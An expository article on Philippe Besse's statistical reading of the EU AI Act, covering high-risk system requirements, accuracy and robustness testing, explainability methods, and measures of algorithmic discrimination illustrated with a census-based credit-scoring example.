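# Philippe Besse on certifying AI systems and complying with the EU AI Act

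## Philippe Besse and his reading of the AI Act

Philippe Besse is a French statistician at INSA Toulouse, an engineering school, and at the Toulouse Mathematics Institute. He is also affiliated with Université Laval in Quebec through OBVIA, an observatory on the social effects of AI. Since 2021 he has written several analyses of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI. He writes them from the point of view of a mathematician or data scientist who has to build a system and then show that it complies.

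Besse had already spent some years on the legal and ethical risks of machine learning, that is, of algorithms that learn to predict from past examples. Much of this work was joint with the lawyer Céline Castets-Renard. A 2019 article with Castets-Renard and two mathematicians asked whether everyday AI can be ethical, and a 2020 article took up health care. Four later texts matter here:

- Besse (2021), in *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA*, dated 18 March 2021, about a month before the first draft of the Act;
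- Besse (2021), in *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d'IA (AI Act)*, a first analysis of that draft, dated 8 June;
- Besse's revised *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d'IA (AI Act)* (2021), dated 2 December;
- Besse (2022), in *European Compliance of AI Systems*, the version that appeared in the journal *Statistique et Société* that December.

All four predate the final law, so Besse's remarks about particular articles concern the draft of April 2021.

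The March paper explains why Besse, a statistician, wanted a new law. He wrote about software rather than science fiction, specifically software that helps people make decisions such as granting a loan, choosing a treatment, blocking a payment or watching a suspect more closely. Each decision follows from a prediction that the algorithm bases on the most similar cases in its training data. Besse named four main risks: leaks of personal data, wrong predictions, opacity and discrimination. These risks depend on one another, so a designer is always looking for a compromise among them.

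Existing law covered the four unevenly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) dealt with the first. No general rule required anyone to publish an algorithm's risk of error, as pollsters must do for a survey. Only French public administrations had a duty to explain their decisions. Discrimination was a criminal offence, but the law provided no measure that a victim could use to prove that an algorithm had discriminated.

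### The Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021). Parliament voted for an amended text on 13 March 2024, and the Council of member states followed on 21 May (European Parliament and Council, *règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A further regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*).

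The AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes by risk, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It bans practices of unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet a list of requirements. A third class is subject to transparency rules, under which chatbot providers must let people know that they are talking to a machine and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems are free of obligations. While preparing the proposal, the Commission expected about 85% of systems to fall into this last class.

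Almost all of Besse's analysis concerns high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. Product-related systems are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts, or safety parts of those products. Annex I of the Act (Annex II in the draft) lists the relevant product laws. Annex III systems are those with sensitive uses, which Annex III lists in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and justice.

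Besse advises designers to read these lists closely, because small differences in use determine whether a system counts as high-risk. The draft listed bank credit scores and scores of an individual's likelihood of reoffending as high-risk, but did not explicitly mention software that predicts crime by neighbourhood, such as PredPol. It also treated tools for judges as high-risk, but not tools for law firms.

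Three roles recur throughout. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's current definitions, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority; the draft and Besse call it the "user" (*utilisateur*). The affected person, Besse's *usager*, is the individual the deployer deals with, such as a bank's client, a job candidate or a litigant. Besse complains that the draft protected the deployer, as a customer, but neglected the affected person.

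A provider declares that a high-risk system meets the requirements by putting the CE marking on it, which is also used on toys and electrical goods. The system can then be marketed throughout the EU. As Besse read the draft, an independent body had to check product-related systems first, while the provider's own declaration was enough for Annex III systems.

### From ethics to compliance

Besse's main thesis is that the Act replaces voluntary ethics with a legal duty. According to the 2022 article, Europe is moving from hoping that AI will be ethical to requiring conformity, and systems that conform receive the CE marking.

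The argument for welcoming this goes back to the March 2021 paper. Technology companies began signing charters for beneficial AI in the mid-2010s, and public institutions followed with declarations of their own. Besse thinks the companies acted out of a need for people's trust, not altruism. Without that trust they lose the data their profits depend on, and the fall in Facebook's share price after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how expensive distrust can be. Because the companies still put the share price and the dividend first, Besse expects people to trust legal protection far more readily than good intentions, which may amount to "ethical washing".

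By 2022 Besse goes further, arguing that the repeated convictions of the big digital firms, notably for abuse of a dominant position, prove that charters are useless. The convictions are weaker evidence than he suggests, because binding law already forbids abuse of a dominant position, so they could equally show that binding law fails to deter. The argument from incentives is better, since a charter carries no penalty, whereas the draft AI Act provided for fines of 2, 4 or 6% of annual turnover, depending on the breach.

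In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha also writes that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Under Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the rules for high-risk systems should still take account of the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group wrote in 2019. (Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret them.) Besse regretted that the draft left environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct, with no duty to weigh a system's energy and storage use against its usefulness.

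The second half of the thesis concerns the designer's work. In a contest on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions, only the score counts, and the winners tend to be what Besse calls inextricable stacks of opaque algorithms. Under the Act, a designer must satisfy constraints on confidentiality, accuracy, robustness, explainability and discrimination all at once, and improving one can worsen another. A more complex model may predict better but be harder to explain, and a team that refuses to collect data on ethnic origin protects privacy but cannot measure ethnic bias.

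Besse thinks no single formula can settle such conflicts. The designer looks for the "least bad" solution, which combines technical choices with economic, legal and political ones, and must then write down the reasons for it. Recital 49 of the draft fits this reading, since it called for an appropriate level of accuracy, in line with the state of the art, rather than the highest attainable. Besse also welcomes a consequence for the profession. After years of leaving everything to automatic procedures, it is returning to the slow examination of data that statisticians have always done.

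### Articles 9 to 15

Seven articles carry the technical constraints. Their numbers are the same in the draft and in the final Act.

- Article 9, risk management. The provider must identify a system's risks and remove or at least reduce them, throughout the system's life. In June 2021 Besse hoped that official standards would make this concrete. By December Besse doubted that anyone could write them for Annex III systems, whose fields differ too much, and the 2022 article starts its commentary at Article 10.
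- Article 10, data. Before training, the provider must examine and document the data and look for possible biases. Besse calls this article fundamental, partly because it let providers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under safeguards, in order to detect bias. The 2026 amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a, to which the cross-references in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now point.
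- Article 11, documentation. The provider must write a technical file before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. For Besse this reverses the burden of proof: the designer has to show that the team did what was technically possible for safety, quality, explainability and non-discrimination.
- Article 12, logging. The system must keep a record of its operation. Besse notes that earlier EU texts had no such duty, and that without a log nobody can tell when a system needs retraining or should stop.
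- Article 13, transparency. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output, and must receive instructions that state its accuracy, where appropriate for the particular groups on whom it will be used. Besse regards this as the delicate point, since sophisticated learning algorithms are opaque and research on explaining them is unsettled.
- Article 14, human oversight. People must supervise the system while it is in use, so as to prevent or limit harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.
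- Article 15, accuracy and robustness. The provider must declare how accurate the system is, and the system must withstand errors, faults and attacks. This fills the gap about error rates that Besse had pointed to in March 2021. For systems that go on learning after release, Besse recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that malicious users corrupted.

### What counts as AI

These duties apply only to software that counts as an "AI system", and Besse changed his position on the definition of that term. The draft defined an AI system as software that uses one or more of the techniques listed in its Annex I, which fell into three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods; and statistical and optimisation methods. Besse called this definition pragmatic and very flexible, because the legislator could revise the list as technology changed.

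In both 2021 analyses, Besse read the list as including procedural algorithms, which are programs that carry out fixed decision rules, such as calculating a tax or a welfare benefit. In the 2022 article, Besse instead writes that the definitions leave out procedural algorithms that apply the rules of legislation, and gives benefit calculations as the example. Besse does not explain the change, though the article mentions that the EU institutions were still debating the list.

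Expert systems stayed on the list in every version, and they too run on rules that people wrote. Unlike a benefit calculator, which follows steps laid down by its programmer, an expert system has no path fixed in advance. It has a base of rules, a base of observed facts and an inference engine. The engine searches for rules that the facts satisfy, applies them, adds the conclusions to the facts and searches again, until it reaches a decision or cannot reach one.

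Fixed rules can still treat people unfairly. Under French law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Besse's example is Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to French higher education. Allocating places is harmless in itself, but institutions also rank their applicants, and some may weight marks by school of origin, so that a city-centre lycée counts for more than a suburban one. Such a formula can disadvantage poor applicants and those of certain ethnic origins, even though neither poverty nor ethnic origin is a criterion. The ministry publishes the platform's code, as Besse had noted in March 2021, but institutions may keep their local rules confidential. Besse adds that rules can be too complex for an expert to see all their effects by reading them, and proposes analysing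 the resulting decisions with the same statistical tools used for learning algorithms.

The final Act dropped the list of techniques. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Inference is the deciding criterion. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but includes machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge.

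A plain benefit calculator therefore falls outside the Act, as Besse wrote in 2022, while an expert system is covered. Parcoursup is harder to classify. The European Commission counts search and optimisation methods among the knowledge-based approaches and mentions sorting and matching as operations these systems use to reason, which describes an admissions platform rather well. But people alone choose the weights that worry Besse, and a ranking formula that only applies those weights looks like the kind of software that recital 12 excludes.

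The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to settle such cases, but they have also been criticised. In Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), lawyers found that the draft guidelines repeated and magnified recital 12's contradictions about human-made rules. A second dispute, over regression, concerns Besse's own field. In a passage quoted by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the guidelines exclude from the definition systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples. Logistic regression is a classic way to compute a credit score. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion holds only for mathematical optimisation and that the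 Act covers other uses of regression. This reading is more convincing because a regression model that scores loan applicants derives its weights from data, which is what recital 12 means by inference.

French law gives some protection to people assessed with a procedural algorithm. An administration that uses an algorithm to help make a decision must tell the person concerned, on request, which data it used, how it weighted them and what part the algorithm played. Besse judged this duty more or less workable for procedural algorithms and inapplicable to opaque learning ones, which is almost the reverse of the Act's coverage. But the duty only gives one person an account of one decision. Detecting whether a rule disadvantages a whole group requires examining many decisions, and Besse notes that French law does not require anyone to calculate the usual measure of such disadvantage.

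## Testing data quality, accuracy, robustness and explainability

Statisticians routinely examine many decisions at once. In the 2022 article, Besse argues that well-known tools, taught at master's level, suit the technical duties that the draft Act placed on high-risk systems, and may even be enough to meet them. The provider must now also justify each choice and record the result.

### Data

Article 10 requires the provider to show, before training the system, that the data are representative of the people the system will assess. The provider must then examine each variable, which Besse describes as long and tedious work.

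Almost every dataset has missing values. The provider can drop the incomplete records or impute the gaps, that is, estimate the missing values from the other variables. Dropping records is safe only if the gaps fall at random. If self-employed applicants are the ones who leave the income box empty, deleting their records removes them from the data. Someone who knows the source has to check the outliers, because a monthly income of €300,000 may be a typing error or a very rich client. The provider also counts the cases in each group, since an algorithm is likely to make more mistakes about people who rarely appear in its training data. These checks produce simple figures, such as the share of missing values in each variable, and a record of how the team handled the problems it found.

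As Besse quoted it in June 2021, the draft of Article 10 required training, validation and test data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, a standard that no real data set about people can meet. The final wording, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces, asks for "sufficiently representative" data that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. This suits Besse's methods better, because imputation and outlier detection are meant for data that may have gaps or errors. Neither version sets a numerical threshold, so the provider has to argue that its data are good enough.

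Providers cannot always check their data fully. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that many providers rely on data collected by third parties or on open data with incomplete documentation. They propose matching the level of control to the harm that bad data could cause.

### Choosing a measure of accuracy

Only high-risk systems are subject to a direct legal duty of accuracy, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), and breaches of the high-risk requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million. Yet *Article 15* requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and does not specify a minimum or the metrics that the provider must declare. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) adds that accuracy in the Act covers how well the system achieves its purpose, not just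 the proportion of correct predictions, and that showing this may take several metrics.

Besse starts from what the system predicts. For a quantity, such as income, the usual measure of error is the squared error. Suppose three predictions are off by 1, 1 and 10. The average absolute error is 4 and the average squared error is 34, nearly all of it due to the third prediction. An algorithm that minimises squared error will therefore adjust more to outliers than one that minimises absolute error.

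There are many more accuracy measures for systems that predict classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", and the choice is critical when one class is rare. For example, an imaginary bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 will default. One system predicts that everyone will repay. Another flags 55 people as likely defaulters and is right about 15 of them.

| | Flags nobody | Flags 55 people |
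|---|---|---|
| Defaults missed | 20 | 5 |
| Good clients flagged | 0 | 40 |
| Error rate | 2% | 4.5% |
| F2 score | 0 | 0.56 |
| Cost of errors | €200,000 | €70,000 |

The useless system has the lower error rate. The F-beta score corrects for this by combining precision P (the share of flagged people who do default, here 15 of 55) with recall R (the share of defaulters whom the system flags, 15 of 20). The formula is Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), and a β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision. Another option is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good client. A system that treats everyone alike scores 0.5, no better than chance.

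The last row of the table uses a cost matrix, which puts a price on each kind of error. The bank's prices are €10,000 for a missed default and €500 for turning away a good client. If a wrongful refusal counts as a €5,000 loss, because the refused client's interests matter too, the second system costs €250,000 and the first is cheaper again. Statistics can be used to calculate the cost of errors under any set of prices but not to determine which set is right, so the provider's reasons for its choice matter as much as the score.

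### Test data and the limits of prediction

The score also depends on the cases used to compute it. Besse explains that the draft distinguished three sets of data. The algorithm fits its parameters, such as the weights of a regression, on the training set. The designer uses the validation set to choose settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. The test set provides an independent measurement before the system goes on the market. Without this separation, an algorithm flexible enough to memorise its training cases would score very well and then fail on new people, a fault known as overfitting.

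Academic researchers often create the test set by randomly sampling the data they already have. Besse warns that this overstates performance. The records may all come from the same equipment or operator, and the same team has cleaned them, so the sample lacks defects found in real use. Besse blames this habit, along with the pressure to publish, for many irreproducible results and for algorithms that nobody could certify. Test data should resemble the inputs the system will receive in operation, including their flaws.

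That advice is sound but hard to follow before launch, when such data may not exist. In lending the problem never fully goes away, because a bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. This makes monitoring after launch more important, and Besse wants it to continue for the system's whole life.

Even a well-designed test may give a disappointing result. Besse thinks media hype has led people to overrate AI, especially its ability to predict individual behaviour, such as whether someone will resign or commit a violent act. That behaviour depends on many factors, some of them unobservable, whereas a controlled industrial process depends on a limited, known set.

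Two difficulties weaken predictions about individuals. With very many variables, even the most similar past cases resemble a new one only loosely, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. More data and better algorithms can ease that problem, but they cannot supply a factor that nobody recorded, such as an illness the applicant has not mentioned. Besse gives no figures for how weak individual predictions are, which must vary by field. Still, these difficulties explain how a score can be useful across thousands of clients and wrong about many of them.

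*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* offers a way to assess a model's performance for individuals. Predictive multiplicity arises when several models are about equally accurate overall but give the same person different predictions. If nine such models approve an applicant and the tenth refuses, the refusal depends more on the designer's choice of model than on anything about the applicant, which an overall accuracy rate does not show.

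### Robustness and resilience

Besse links robustness to abnormal data. During training, the designer looks for outliers and chooses an error measure that limits their influence. In operation, the system should detect inputs unlike anything in its training data and not propose a decision for them. The detection threshold is hard to set because a strict one sends many ordinary cases to a human, while a loose one lets the system guess about people its training data doesn't cover. Applicants with unusual lives will also be flagged as atypical more often than others, so someone has to be ready to handle their cases.

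Besse uses "resilience" to mean the ability to keep vital functions going when something breaks. It matters most in critical equipment such as connected medical devices and piloting aids. If a sensor fails, the system might run on an algorithm that tolerates missing inputs, impute the lost values, switch to a degraded mode with fewer functions, or raise an alarm and shut down. Besse does not propose a measure of resilience, but a provider could estimate it by deleting, say, a tenth of the inputs at random and recording how far accuracy falls.

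The final version of Article 15 partly fits this approach, since it suggests backup or fail-safe plans. But it also covers attacks such as corrupting the training data and crafting inputs that cause mistakes, and Besse's only test for these is the search for anomalies. An attacker who knows the detector can design inputs to get past it.

Legal scholars and engineers find Article 15 unclear. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the rules on it are not specific enough, even though harmonised standards are being developed.

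### Explaining a system and its decisions

Besse wrote in 2022 that it was far too early for operational guidance on meeting Article 13's requirement for interpretable output. One review already listed more than 400 references, and Besse expected the best methods to emerge through a kind of natural selection. In the meantime, he suggested that a provider should ask who wants the explanation and whether it concerns the whole model or one decision.

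For the whole model, much depends on the algorithm. A linear model multiplies each variable by a weight, and a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, so people can read either one directly as long as it stays small. Besse treats all other learning algorithms as opaque and offers two ways round the problem:

- A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small tree, trained to imitate the opaque one. The share of cases on which the two agree shows how far to trust it.
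- Permutation importance measures how much a variable matters. The designer shuffles its values among the people in the data and records how much accuracy drops. If two variables carry nearly the same information, though, shuffling one may change little, and both will look unimportant.

The explanation of a single decision depends more on who it is for. A designer wants to find the cause of an error, perhaps too few examples of some group, and then retrain the system. An affected person wants to know why the bank refused them a loan. The bank can answer with a surrogate model that holds only near that person's case, as the LIME method does. It can also give a counterfactual example, the closest situation that would have led to the opposite decision, such as an income €300 a month higher. Where neither is possible, as in some medical diagnoses, Besse settles for stating the risk of error.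 In the 2022 article he adds that models are often opaque because the reality they represent is complex, and that a simpler model may predict badly.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) provide some of the missing guidance in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 explanation algorithms. About 91% of the algorithms appeared in fewer than ten of the surveys, so the surveys concentrate on a minority of them. They scored ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model and stability, meaning that similar cases receive similar explanations.

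Several of the methods that Besse suggested did badly on stability. Surrogate decision trees, LIME and the counterfactual generator DiCE all scored 1. SHAP, which credits each variable with its average contribution to the prediction across all possible orders of adding the variables, had the best all-round results. It scored 4 for stability and 5 on two of the three measures of faithfulness. The scores are expert ratings rather than measurements. The researchers revised first estimates from ChatGPT, and Sovrano and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove compliance.

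*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that SHAP also has weaknesses: it reports correlations rather than causes, people can manipulate it, and it takes a lot of computation for models other than trees. Like Besse, the paper recommends different methods for different audiences, with SHAP for auditors and counterfactuals for affected persons, but it warns that counterfactuals can also teach people to game the system. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each explanation a card that states what the explanation does and does not guarantee, and gives examples for counterfactuals in lending and SHAP in medical diagnosis.

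*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) rejects any attempt to explain an opaque model after the fact, on the grounds that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation and not the model that made the decision. This is a serious objection to surrogates but a weaker one to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the real model can enter the changed income and see whether the answer changes. It also strengthens the case for using a small transparent model wherever the loss of accuracy is tolerable.

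### The technical documentation

The results of all these checks go into the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must set out the logic of the algorithms, what the system optimises for and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must say where the data came from and how the team selected, labelled and cleaned them. For the tests, it must contain:

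- the metrics, and why they are appropriate for this system;
- the expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups;
- the test logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

Annex IV also requires the provider to record any trade-off it made to satisfy the different requirements. The provider must therefore document the "least bad" compromise that Besse describes, and an inspector can ask, for example, why the team gave up two points of accuracy for a model that a loan officer can understand.

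Besse overstates the file's role in the 2022 article, which says that the provider gives the exhaustive documentation to the deployer. According to Besse's own June 2021 summary, Article 11 of the draft meant this documentation for the national authorities. The deployer receives only the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must, where applicable, include information that helps explain the system's output, but they need not include the full account of how the team built it.

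### Beyond supervised learning

Besse chose to concentrate on supervised learning, in which every training case comes with a known answer, and left out some other kinds of algorithm. The methods work best on structured data, meaning tables with one row per person and one column per variable. The draft AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Lawmakers added them later as generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

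*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's high-risk requirements into 66 concrete checks, of which only 13 test data or systems. The others are controls on how an organisation works, such as who can override the system or whether someone tracks document versions, and statistics contributes little to them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds a similar division within the Act, with technical requirements concentrated in Articles 10, 13, 14 and 15, while Articles 9, 11 and 12 mainly concern process and documentation. Besse's claim that master's-level statistics may be enough is therefore plausible only for the technical requirements.

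Besse's toolkit has gaps even here. He covers under-represented groups, explanations of single decisions, changes in the data over time and some form of fallback, all of which are in the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues. He omits other tests they list, including stress tests under extreme loads, deliberate fault injection, "red team" attacks and calibration. Calibration is a surprising omission for a statistician. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 applicants a 10% risk of default, about ten of them should default. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

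These methods are even harder to apply to language models, because many of their outputs have no single right answer against which to count errors. The same model may also respond differently to the same input, and Bisconti and Galisai note that harmful behaviour can emerge from complex interactions with prompts and tools, which makes any single score unreliable. They recommend checking that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, and reporting them with confidence intervals. Data is also harder to check, since a company that builds on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the data used to train it. If a provider develops a system without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data. On explainability, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a large model's attention weights, which show how strongly it connects parts of its input,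 do not explain its output.

Some of Besse's methods still apply to language models. If a recruiter uses one to sort CVs into "interview" and "reject", the final output is a class, so the provider can apply error rates, a cost matrix and a realistic test set. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for providers, including what numerical threshold corresponds to an "appropriate" level of robustness. Besse's methods would help a provider check robustness against a threshold, but they would not help the provider choose that threshold.

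*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) reports that industry representatives doubted that logistic regression counts as AI. If their view prevailed, some of the models that Besse's methods can check most easily would fall outside the Act.

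## Measuring discrimination, with a credit-scoring example

A credit score can be accurate overall and easy to explain, and still disadvantage women. In the strict statistical sense, a decision is fair if it is independent of the sensitive variable, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which discrimination is in principle forbidden. Besse finds this definition not very useful in practice for detecting or reducing bias. Since legal texts mostly compare a protected group with everyone else, he uses a sensitive variable with only two values, such as women and men.

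Choosing a measure of discrimination is harder than calculating it. The law defines fairness only as the absence of discrimination, and academics have proposed dozens of indicators. Saporta, in *Équité, explicabilité, paradoxes et biais*, cites a count of more than twenty, some of them incompatible with one another. The AI Act doesn't specify which to use, and Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, thinks its rules might refer to both traditional discrimination law and these statistical fairness measures. Besse picks three levels of bias on which he sees a consensus emerging.

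### The three levels

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the system's decision (1 if favourable), Y is the true outcome, and S is 0 for the protected group and 1 for everyone else. Each ratio equals 1 when the two groups fare the same on that measure.

- Disparate impact (DI) compares how often the groups receive a favourable decision: P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) / P(Ŷ=1 | S=1). If a bank approves 30% of women and 60% of men, DI is 0.5. A low DI often comes from systemic bias, a disadvantage already present in society and so in the training data.
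- The error ratio compares how often the system is wrong about each group: P(Ŷ≠Y | S=0) / P(Ŷ≠Y | S=1). It tends to exceed 1 when the training data contain few members of the protected group, an early criticism of facial recognition.
- The false positive ratio is P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=0) / P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=1), and the false negative ratio is P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, S=0) / P(Ŷ=0 | Y=1, S=1). In lending, a false positive is a loan for someone who should not have got one, and a false negative is a wrongful refusal. Two groups can have the same error rate while one gets most of the undeserved loans and the other most of the wrongful refusals.

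DI has the longest legal history. California's fair employment commission introduced the four-fifths rule in 1971, and US federal guidelines on hiring have included it since 1978. An employer whose DI is below 0.8 must give an economic justification. American vendors of recruitment software therefore build in automatic bias correction. France has no such rule. Its equality ombudsman and data protection authority only suggest that personnel departments keep confidential tables of ethnic origin, from which anyone with access could calculate a DI.

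### Confidence intervals

Each ratio is an estimate, and another sample of people would give a different value. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, object that most studies report a DI without saying how reliable it is. They derive its approximate distribution for large samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval of DI ± 1.96 × SE. The standard error, SE, simplifies to:

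SE = DI × √[(1 − p₀)/k₀ + (1 − p₁)/k₁]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the approval rates in the protected group and the other group, and k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of people approved.

Suppose a bank approves 70 of 200 women (35%) and 200 of 400 men (50%). DI is 0.70, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. SE is 0.70 × √(0.65/70 + 0.50/200), about 0.076, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.85. Because it includes 0.8, the shortfall could be due to chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.75, entirely below the threshold, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

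In a well-known set of German credit records, Besse and colleagues found a DI by origin of 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data do not establish discrimination. The data do not rule it out either, since the interval extends well below 0.8, so the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. The formal test in their paper assumes that DI is too low unless the evidence shows otherwise. This fits the AI Act as Besse reads it, with the burden of proof on the provider.

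These intervals work well for large groups. On the census data described below, 1,000 random resamples gave practically the same interval as the formula. Small groups are harder to assess. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured gender gaps in predictions of people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 records, the gap for surgeons sometimes changed sign from one sample to the next. At 10,000 records, the test set contained only 41 predicted surgeons. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that group size can itself bias the usual metrics, and proposes a significance test for small groups. A provider with plenty of data may therefore still be unable to conclude much about a minority within it.

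### The census example

Besse demonstrates the three levels on 45,000 records from a 1994 US census. Each record gives a person's sex, age, type of job, education, marital status, ethnic origin, weekly hours, financial gains and losses, and whether they have a child. The algorithm predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, which stands in for creditworthiness. Besse splits the records at random into 29,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. A random test set is good enough for a teaching example, but he warns designers of real systems against using one.

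In the data, 11.6% of women and 31.5% of men have high incomes. Besse reports a DI of 0.38, although the two percentages give 0.37. The women work fewer hours on average and hold less senior jobs, though education does not seem to differ by sex.

| | DI by sex |
|---|---|
| Incomes in the data | 0.38 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression without the sex variable | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.36 |

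Logistic regression makes the disadvantage worse, and its confidence interval does not overlap with that of the data. One likely reason is the usual cut-off at a score of 0.5. Suppose 30% of the women in some occupation have high incomes, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them from the other 70%. The model gives all the women in that occupation a score of about 0.3 and so predicts a low income for every one.

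A random forest, which combines many decision trees, roughly reproduces the original gap and is slightly more accurate than the regression, at 0.86 against 0.84, but it is opaque. A single tree with about a hundred leaves is also more accurate than the regression, but when Besse cuts it to about ten leaves so that people can read it, its accuracy falls to the regression's level. Sophisticated algorithms do not always reproduce the original gap as closely as the forest does. In the 2020 paper, every model that Besse and colleagues tested widened the gap between the sexes, including a neural network and gradient boosting, which was the most accurate model.

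### Proxies and the failure of paired testing

Removing sex from the data barely changes the result, because the algorithm can still use working hours, occupation, marital status and children, which together carry much of the same information. Besse and colleagues found that training on equal numbers of men and women did not help either.

Proxies also defeat paired testing, the established way to expose discrimination by people. A tester sends an employer two CVs that differ only in, for example, the applicant's sex, and compares the replies. The French labour ministry commissions surveys with thousands of such pairs, and French courts have accepted the method as evidence since 2006. When Besse switches the recorded sex and nothing else, the ratio is 0.90, above 0.8. A woman's record still has her hours, job and family situation after the switch, so the algorithm treats it much as before.

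Besse and colleagues describe a program that always passes this test. It makes each prediction twice, once for each sex, and returns the more favourable answer. Changing the recorded sex therefore never changes the decision, but DI hardly improves.

Besse goes too far in concluding that paired testing is completely unsuited to detecting algorithmic discrimination. A ratio near 1 is good evidence that recorded sex has little direct effect on the decisions, which matters for the ban on direct discrimination. But paired testing misses indirect discrimination, which works through apparently neutral criteria. A low DI does not prove that anyone has discriminated. The French banking supervisor ACPR (2026) treats disparity, bias and discrimination as three separate levels of analysis, and DI measures only disparity. Part of the disparity here consists of real differences in income, which the system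 is meant to predict.

Calculating DI also requires a record of each person's group, which is a problem for characteristics such as ethnic origin. According to a presentation by ACPR (2026), the 2026 amendment makes this easier for banks by allowing deployers, as well as providers, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary.

### Who benefits from the errors

Besse gives a full set of error rates for the simplified tree:

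| | Women | Men | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 7.9% | 17% | 0.36 |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 8.1% | 0.20 |
| False negative rate | 41% | 38% | 1.08 |

The printed error ratio does not match the rates beside it, since 7.9 divided by 17 is about 0.46. The other two rows, combined with the shares of high earners, imply error rates of about 6.2% for women and 17.5% for men, and a ratio of about 0.35. The 7.9% is therefore probably wrong.

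By either figure, the tree makes far fewer mistakes about women, although the sample contains twice as many men. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the $50,000 cut-off. Only about one woman in nine earned more than that in 1994, so the low error rate for women is as uninformative as the one in the bank example, where defaulters were rare.

Besse therefore gives the most weight to false positives. A man with a low income has an 8.1% chance of a favourable decision, compared with 1.6% for a woman with a low income. The difference in false negatives also disadvantages women, but it is not statistically significant. In Besse's view, the bank takes more risks for men even though it is more often wrong about them, which is unfair to women.

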